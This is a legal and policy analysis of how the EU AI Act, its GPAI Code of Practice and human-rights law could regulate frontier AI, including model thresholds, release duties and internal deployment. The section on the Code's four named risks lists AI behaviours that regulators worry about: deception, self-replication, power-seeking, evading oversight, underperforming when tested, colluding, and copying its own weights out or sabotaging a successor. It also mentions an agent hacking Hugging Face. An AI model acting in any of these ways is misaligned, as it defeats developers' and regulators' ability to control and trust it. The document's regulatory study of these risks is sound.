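# The EU AI Act and human-rights law as a basis for regulating advanced AI

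## The two bodies of law and the systems they are tested on

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that governs the sale and use of AI in the Union's 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules take effect in stages up to 2028. Human-rights law is older and much broader. It consists mainly of treaties, most of them written after the Second World War, in which states commit to protecting the rights of people under their authority, including the rights to life, privacy and a fair trial. Lawyers and policymakers who want to govern very advanced AI with existing law often start from one of these two.

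The AI Act places duties on the companies that make and use AI, and gives regulators the power to inspect and fine them. Human-rights treaties place duties on governments, so a person harmed by an AI company can invoke them only against a state, for what the state did or failed to prevent.

### The AI Act as product-safety law

The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in the same basic way. Manufacturers must ensure a product meets safety requirements before selling it, and national inspectors can later take unsafe products off the market. The AI Act extends this method to AI. Article 1, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two aims for the Act, a working single market for AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

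Under the Act's product-safety approach, a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its published answers to questions about the Act. The maker's instructions, sales material and technical documents establish that purpose. Software that ranks texts is high-risk if its maker sells it for sorting job applications, but carries almost no duties if its maker sells it for sorting film reviews. Classifying by purpose works for a tool with one job but less well for a model that can write code, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, and the Act has separate rules for such models.

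The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These are either safety-relevant parts of products like medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. The third level includes chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level and have no extra duties.

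Article 5 bans:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV;
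- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions;
- generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Every item describes something that people do to other people with AI. None limits how capable a system may become or requires that its operators can switch it off. The ban on intimate images and abuse material comes closest to a rule about capability, because it also covers a system whose maker never intended such output, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the maker has not put adequate safeguards in place. But the ban concerns release and use, and recital 12 of the amending law that introduced it, the European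 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves makers free to develop the underlying capability.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A system is what people use, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface and tools to OpenAI's GPT models.

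All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to those models. The European Commission includes loss of control among these risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

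A *provider* develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that uses the tool is a deployer. One company can be both. A provider's location does not matter, so a Californian company that offers its model in the Union has the same duties as a French one. The Act also applies to providers and deployers abroad when people in the Union use their system's output.

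The Act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, or to most research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market.

### Who supervises whom

Only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It is also the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise such systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise other systems and most deployers, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

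If OpenAI sells an assistant built on its own model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI. If a German start-up builds a recruiting tool on the same model, a German authority supervises the start-up, while the AI Office still supervises the underlying model. National authorities supervise the employers in their countries that use either product.

Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises, question staff, copy records and seal premises. It can also charge a company daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies. The Office can enter premises only in the Union, though, and several leading developers are American. The journalist Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million for breaches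 of the rules on models.

Staffing is the weaker side. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, which is a weaker commitment than a specific number would be. The Office has at least started work, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as the lawyer Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

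### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans in the list above |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
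| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Model providers thus had a year in which they owed duties but faced no fines from the Commission.

The last two dates are new. The high-risk duties for sensitive uses were due on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The amending regulation of July 2026, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. In May, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) had presented the reform as a way to help European business. The regulation itself gives the more practical reason that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. The European standards bodies had missed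 their deadline of August 2025.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may never come under the high-risk rules. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged recruiting tool from 2027 for years without the high-risk rules ever applying to it.

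### Human-rights law and whom it binds

Four documents matter most here, and they differ in legal force.

The modern human-rights system began with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states as one, although many lawyers regard parts of it as customary international law.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) turned much of the Declaration into treaty law. It binds the more than 170 states that have ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but China, the other leading country in AI, signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it. Enforcement is also weak. A committee of experts reviews reports from governments, but it can hear individual complaints only against states that have separately agreed to this, and the United States has not.

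The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) has the strongest enforcement system. It binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and includes non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. People who have exhausted their options in a state's national courts can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind it.

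The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights connects the AI Act to human-rights law. It has been binding since 2009 and applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Protecting Charter rights is one of the AI Act's aims, and the AI Office must comply with the Charter when it investigates a company. The amended Act also lets national bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law obtain documentation on AI systems through the market regulators.

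Lawyers commonly divide a state's human-rights obligations into three duties. The duty to *respect* rights means that the state must not violate them itself. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Strasbourg court found a breach of this kind after Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest a man for a peaceful solo protest. The duty to *protect* means that the state must act against threats from others, including companies. This duty matters most for privately developed AI, because a government can be at fault for leaving a danger unregulated even if it did not create that danger. The extent of the duty depends on the courts' case law on "positive obligations". The duty to *fulfil* means that the state must set up what people need to enjoy their rights in practice, such as working courts and regulators.

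Human-rights law applies to companies only indirectly. They cannot join the treaties, and nobody can sue them in Strasbourg. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the Principles are not binding. Some Charter rights are a partial exception. In *Egenberger* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that a job applicant could rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a case against a church-affiliated employer.

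In most cases, then, protecting people's rights depends on the state being willing and able to regulate. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Superintelligens, makt og menneskerettigheter* ("Superintelligence, power and human rights"), a joint report with Norway's national human-rights institution, warns that if superintelligent systems operate without public oversight, people's rights will in practice depend on contract terms and the market.

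### Superintelligence and today's agents

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human capabilities across most or all intellectual tasks. Programs that surpass people only at a narrow task such as chess, as some have for decades, do not qualify. The Norwegian Board of Technology points out that many people use the word interchangeably with "artificial general intelligence", which more often means AI at about the human level. People disagree about whether and when superintelligence will arrive. The Board does not treat its arrival as certain, and argues for control because of how severe the consequences of losing control could be.

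The AI Act does not use the term. Its closest equivalent is "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with one another, not with people, so it makes no difference whether a model is more capable than its supervisors.

The AI systems in use in late 2026 can do much more than chat. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and the best agents can often complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. Agents can also do damage. In July 2026, Stan reports, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

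### Five questions

Whether either body of law could govern such systems, or more capable ones, comes down to five questions.

1. **Does the rule apply at the moment the danger arises?** Product-safety law attaches mainly to the point of sale. A dangerous model could do harm earlier, during testing or while its developer uses it in-house.
2. **Who owes the duty?** It may be the provider, the deployer or a state. When an agent built on one company's model acts for another company, the answer may be unclear.
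3. **What must they do?** A duty to write a risk assessment is a long way from a duty to stop.
4. **Who can check and compel them?** A court may rule years after the event, and a regulator may lack staff or have no access to a laboratory in another country.
5. **Would the rule still work if the system were more capable than its overseers?** Much of the law assumes that a competent person can look at what a system does and judge it. Under the high-risk rules, for example, a deployer must put someone in charge of oversight who is, in the European Commission's words, "sufficiently equipped and enabled" to exercise it. A recruiter can check a program's ranking of fifty applicants by reading the fifty applications. There is no equivalent check on work that no human can follow. A regulator who relies on test results has a related problem if the system can recognise a test and behave differently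 during it.

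## Releasing a frontier model on the European market

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, there can be little doubt that Mythos falls under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

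Those rules apply once a company places a model on the Union market, which means making it available there for the first time. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying Mythos to one bank in Frankfurt would on its face be enough. The Commission and Anthropic discussed the model's systemic risks before its launch, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*, which relies on a Courthouse News report. "Formal inquiry" is probably too strong a term for these talks, which took place before the Commission could enforce the rules on models.

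### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

The Act does not explain "significant generality". Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, summarised in its *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines were still current in summer 2026, going by the list in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition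 means.

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, only general-purpose models can carry systemic risk, and the risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those at or above the level of the most advanced models, so a danger that weaker models pose just as much does not count, however serious it is. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the products that other companies build on the model.

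The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the category. A model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission weighs the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

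### The compute threshold

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability at the time the Act entered into force.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training process corrects it. That gives a simple rule:

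training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, above the threshold.
- 70 billion parameters and the same data: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, below it.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would reach it with about 24 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning or generating synthetic training data could also take it over the threshold, because recital 111 counts the compute used for both. The compute customers use to run the model does not count, although a model can often solve harder problems when it has more computing time.

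Falling hardware costs undermine the threshold, because more companies can afford 10^25 operations and the presumption catches models that are no longer near the frontier. The Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In their statement on the final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

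Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. A model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train could then be matched with 1.2 × 10^25 after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. The last model would be as dangerous as the first, but the presumption would not apply to it.

Political pressure has mostly concerned too many models exceeding the compute threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. A higher threshold would exclude more ordinary models, but also more dangerous models that were trained efficiently. Identifying those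 requires capability tests. In February 2026, however, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed its work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged, and it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51(3) obliges it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

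The exact number hardly matters for Mythos, since a model at the frontier has high-impact capabilities by definition. It does matter for models just behind the frontier, and for a type of model that the guidelines seem to omit entirely.

### A dangerous model that may not be general enough

ESM3 is a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The two larger versions are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

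In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that providers of models like ESM3 should have the duties that come with systemic risk, but that the Act probably does not cover these models. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective, and other researchers disagree with it. Peppin and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

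The legal question is whether ESM3 is general enough to count as a general-purpose model. It can clearly become part of many other applications, and it performs several different tasks, but all of them concern proteins. The recitals support both answers. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general, which would include ESM3. Recital 99 gives as its typical example a model that can handle text, audio, images or video. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, but the Commission can use that annex only for a model that is already general-purpose.

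The Commission's guidelines make coverage even less likely. Their criterion is the ability to generate language, because the Commission reasons that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. One of their examples of a model outside the rules is built specifically for physical systems. Since ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present.

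Their case may be stronger than they realise. They put the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. That figure can hardly be right, because the rule above gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite. To reach their figure, the model would have had to train on all that data some 165 times. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, fails the guidelines' test on compute as well as on language.

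The rules may still cover some of the danger indirectly, because the provider of a language model with systemic risk has to consider the tools its model can use, which could include a biology model. But that duty falls on the language model's provider, who has no say over how EvolutionaryScale releases ESM3. The Commission could do more by rewriting its guidelines, because the language criterion appears there and not in the Act.

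### From notification to release

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks can start earlier, when the provider learns that the model will meet the test. A company that plans a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations should therefore notify the Commission well before the model is finished. Partly for this reason, Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos* argues that the AI Office could legally gain some oversight of a model like Mythos before its European launch.

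The provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission rejects arguments that are not good enough. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

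The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists two documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models, in addition to the copyright policy and the summary of training data. Providers must keep records on training, testing and evaluation ready for the authorities, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Open-source providers are exempt from both duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

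Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use;
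- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties are very general, and the Code of Practice turns them into concrete steps. According to Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the duties.

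Anthropic has signed the Code, as Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes. In 2025 Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow it, while Meta declined, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Google and Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show that it complies on transparency and copyright in another way.

For a signatory, the road to release looks like this:

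| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that the model meets, or will meet, the capability test | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Finalise its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages systemic risk; send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Before release | Carry out a full risk assessment and decide whether the risks are acceptable |
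| By the day of release | Give the AI Office a report on the model |
| At least every six months afterwards | Update the report for its most capable models, with some exceptions |

### The four named risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model that the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more severe.
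- **Loss of control:** people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code's entry on loss of control lists these causes: misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI. Companies must also consider whether a model can evade human oversight, recognise an evaluation, automate AI research or collude with other models. The Code requires them to guard against insiders, including AI models themselves, which might copy their own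 parameters outside the company or sabotage the training of a successor.

The Code's wording is unusually direct for a text with legal weight. Unlike the bans in Article 5, the Code covers what a model might do against the wishes of everyone involved, including its developer.

### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

The company first divides each of the four risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a low tier might cover models that help beginners use known attack tools, and a high tier might cover models that break into well-defended networks unaided. The company then explains which safeguards it needs at each tier, and why the risks are acceptable with those safeguards in place.

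The company also has to leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and safeguards may fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. That may mean restricting access or withdrawing a model already on the market, though withdrawal does little once people have downloaded the parameters.

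The evidence comes mainly from model evaluations. The Code regards 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most of them. Evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of carrying one out. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, with two exceptions. A company that looks early enough for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any may go ahead after taking the extra uncertainty into account. A company can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference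 on the relevant benchmarks, so a model that advances the frontier cannot use this exception.

The drafters also anticipated that a model might detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform. Their definition of deception covers this behaviour, and companies must make the best available effort to minimise the risk, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. If the best technique cannot reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming, the company must allow for that uncertainty in its safety margin, but the company decides how large the margin should be.

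### Safeguards, security and the report

Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits the Code well. The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users at first and expanding it gradually as the company learns how people use the model. Mondaq draws the same comparison and adds monitoring for misuse and restrictions on publishing the model's parameters. The fit does not prove that Anthropic acted because of the Code, since a company worried about its model or its reputation might have done the same without it.

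A company must protect its model at least against insiders and against a non-state group with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. It must also protect the model against any other attackers it expects, so it has to guard against a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. These security duties end when the company makes the model's parameters public or securely deletes them.

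The report to the AI Office must justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports by the outside evaluators. The company also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The report is due by the day of release, but if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. Millions of people could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full evidence that it is safe.

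### Fundamental rights get a looser process

The Code names four risks that providers must always assess and expects them to identify others themselves, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Risks to fundamental rights are in the second group. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists them among five broad types of risk from which a company compiles its own list. The Code's examples include threats to privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes. The company then decides which risks on its list are systemic.

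That decision can exclude many rights risks. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much older models also discriminate against job applicants and leak personal data. A provider can therefore argue that its frontier model adds nothing new to these risks and drop them from its list. If a rights risk stays on the list, the provider may still replace measurable tiers with other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk. For the four named risks, it must use measurable tiers.

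In March 2025, while the Code was still a draft, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected to this ranking. They wrote to the Commission that the draft made assessing many risks to rights and democracy voluntary, which in their view the Act did not allow. The final version partly meets this objection by requiring signatories to go through the identification process for all five types of risk, but signatories still largely decide which risks they identify.

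A reasonable argument for the difference is that some risks to fundamental rights become fully visible only in a particular use, as the European Commission points out in its explanation of the high-risk rules. Nobody can tell from a language model alone whether a bank will use it to turn down loan applicants unfairly, whereas its ability to help design a weapon is largely a property of the model. On this view, the rules for high-risk systems, together with existing law on data protection and discrimination, protect rights better. But the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring start only in December 2027. Until then, a rights risk that a model provider leaves off its list may not appear in anyone else's AI Act assessment either.

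### No approval before release

A company can release one of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market without outside approval. An independent body does have to check that some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, meet the requirements before they go on sale. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model before its release, but the company does not have to wait for an evaluation.

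The Act also gives no figure for how much risk is too much. Suppose two companies each have a model that can break into well-defended corporate networks without help. One company's framework rules out a general release at that level of ability, while the other's rules it out only if a model can carry out attacks that shut down a country's power grid, so the second company releases its model. Both frameworks can have measurable tiers, safeguards and a justification. The AI Office can tell the second company that its justification is inadequate, and it has powers to restrict or recall the model, but it has no official limit to cite and would probably be arguing after the release.

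Competition pushes companies towards the laxer choice. CMS makes this point about the United States, where it considers companies largely free to decide whether to release a model, under pressure from shareholders and rivals. Under a European framework, a company must at least give its reasons. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it records the changes and sends the new version to the AI Office.

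The Code addresses commercial pressure partly by separating roles inside the company. Under Commitment 8, the executives who run research and products also manage the risks that come from them. A different executive, who is not responsible for research or products, monitors how they manage those risks, and a committee of the board or a similar body oversees the whole process. These arrangements count as sufficient for large companies, though the Code allows others. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for companies. Such a structure makes it harder for a product team to approve its own model without proper scrutiny, but it helps less when the whole board wants to launch before a competitor does.

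Defenders of the approach can argue that companies had committed to little before. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had written for themselves. The Code ties such company policies to legal duties and gives a regulator access to them. It also widens their scope. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must now consider specific types of risk and examine a model's tendencies and the tools it can use, as well as its abilities.

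The stronger defence is that nobody in 2025 could have specified the correct limit for loss of control, and a wrong number in law is hard to remove, as the history of the compute threshold shows. The Code instead obliges companies to keep up with the state of the art, so the standard rises as methods improve. The drafters also had to stay within the Act, which does not require prior approval, so a voluntary code could not have introduced a licence.

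This defence needs a regulator with enough experts to find the weak points in a company's justification. The chairs, who call their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, made the same point in July 2025. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster hiring and higher pay for technical staff. When enforcement began a year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

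## A model used only inside the company that built it

AI companies often use their best models in-house before anyone outside can. According to company documents cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic seems to have used its Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models internally first. The paper also cites an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A company may also decide never to release a model. Researchers use the term "internal deployment" for the use of a model or system only inside the company that developed it.

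The AI Act does not mention internal deployment, and lawyers have not settled whether the Act applies to it. Suppose a company trains a model in California. Its researchers there use the model to write training code, run experiments and suggest improvements for its successor. The company shares the results with its staff in Dublin, who use them in their own work. No customer has access to the model.

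Pistillo concludes that the Act can apply to much internal use. His case is fairly strong for AI systems but weaker for the models inside them, and most of the duties that matter here concern models.

### Four routes into the Act

Article 2(1) lists the companies and people to whom the Act applies, and Pistillo finds four ways in which it could include internal deployment.

The rule on output is the most promising one in the California company's case. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if their system's output is used in the Union. Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and the definition makes no exception for internal systems. Pistillo's illustration is almost identical to the California case. The company uses the system under its own authority, so it is at least a deployer, and it sends the output to Dublin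 on purpose. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that the boundary between intended and incidental use in the Union is uncertain, but that is mainly a problem for companies that lose track of their output.

The company can easily avoid this rule by keeping the results in California. Only the successor model would later reach Europe, and it is doubtful whether a whole AI model counts as the "output" of the model that helped design it.

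Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". These words fit internal deployment better than any others in the Act. Pistillo adds that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users. But the researchers in the example use the system in California, not in the Union, so this provision does not apply. It would apply as soon as the company gave its Dublin engineers access to the system.

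If the Dublin staff could log in to the system, Article 2(1)(b) would also apply, which covers deployers established or located in the Union. Pistillo sees no limit on the kind of use that makes someone a deployer, and suggests that a foreign developer's European staff could themselves qualify. It seems more natural to treat their employer as the deployer, since they work under its authority. Either way, the Dublin staff in the example are not using the system, because they only receive and read its results.

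The weakest argument is that internal use counts as placing a system on the market. That requires the company to supply the system in the course of a commercial activity, though not necessarily for payment. Pistillo borrows from other EU product law, where commercial activity can include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support his argument, because their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". But he doubts it, since few people would describe giving a tool to one's own staff as putting it on the market. It would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The company in the example has also supplied nothing on the Union market.

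### From the system to the model

Being within the Act's scope creates few duties by itself. A company's duties for a system depend mostly on the system's risk class, and designing AI models is not on the list of high-risk uses. The duties on systemic risks such as loss of control apply to models, so Pistillo also has to show that the Act covers the model itself, and the text supports that claim less well.

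Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition in Article 3(63), which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, is another obstacle. Recital 97 confirms that the duties on models start once a model is on the market. (Recitals are the explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.)

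Pistillo's main answer is that companies rarely use a model on its own. To do research, a model needs tools, permissions, computing power and access to the company's code, and adding these turns it into a system. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. He gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it is built on.

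He also argues that exempting internal general-purpose models, along with the systems built on them, would be odd, because the Act would then apply to an internal system with a narrow model but not to one with a more capable and more dangerous general model. He concedes, though, that this might fit the Act's generally lighter duties for models.

Pistillo's best argument is the one about building models into systems, but Article 3(63) is a problem for it. Recital 97 treats *general-purpose* models as placed on the market, and the article's definition of those models excludes any that a company uses only for research and development before release. Pistillo could reply that, under the recital, the exclusion covers only models whose *sole* purpose is research, development or prototyping, so a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not be excluded. But the word "sole"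 appears only in the recital. Pistillo himself rejects a broad reading of recital 109 because a recital cannot depart from the articles, and a company's lawyers could say the same about his use of recital 97.

A further difficulty is that putting a system into service for the company's own use means using it in the Union, which the California company has not done. The rule on output probably makes the Act apply to the company's system without imposing the duties on its model.

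| What the Dublin staff receive | Best route into the Act | Do the duties on models follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | No |
| Results from the system | Output used in the Union | Probably not |
| Access to the system | Putting into service, or use by a deployer in the Union | Arguably |

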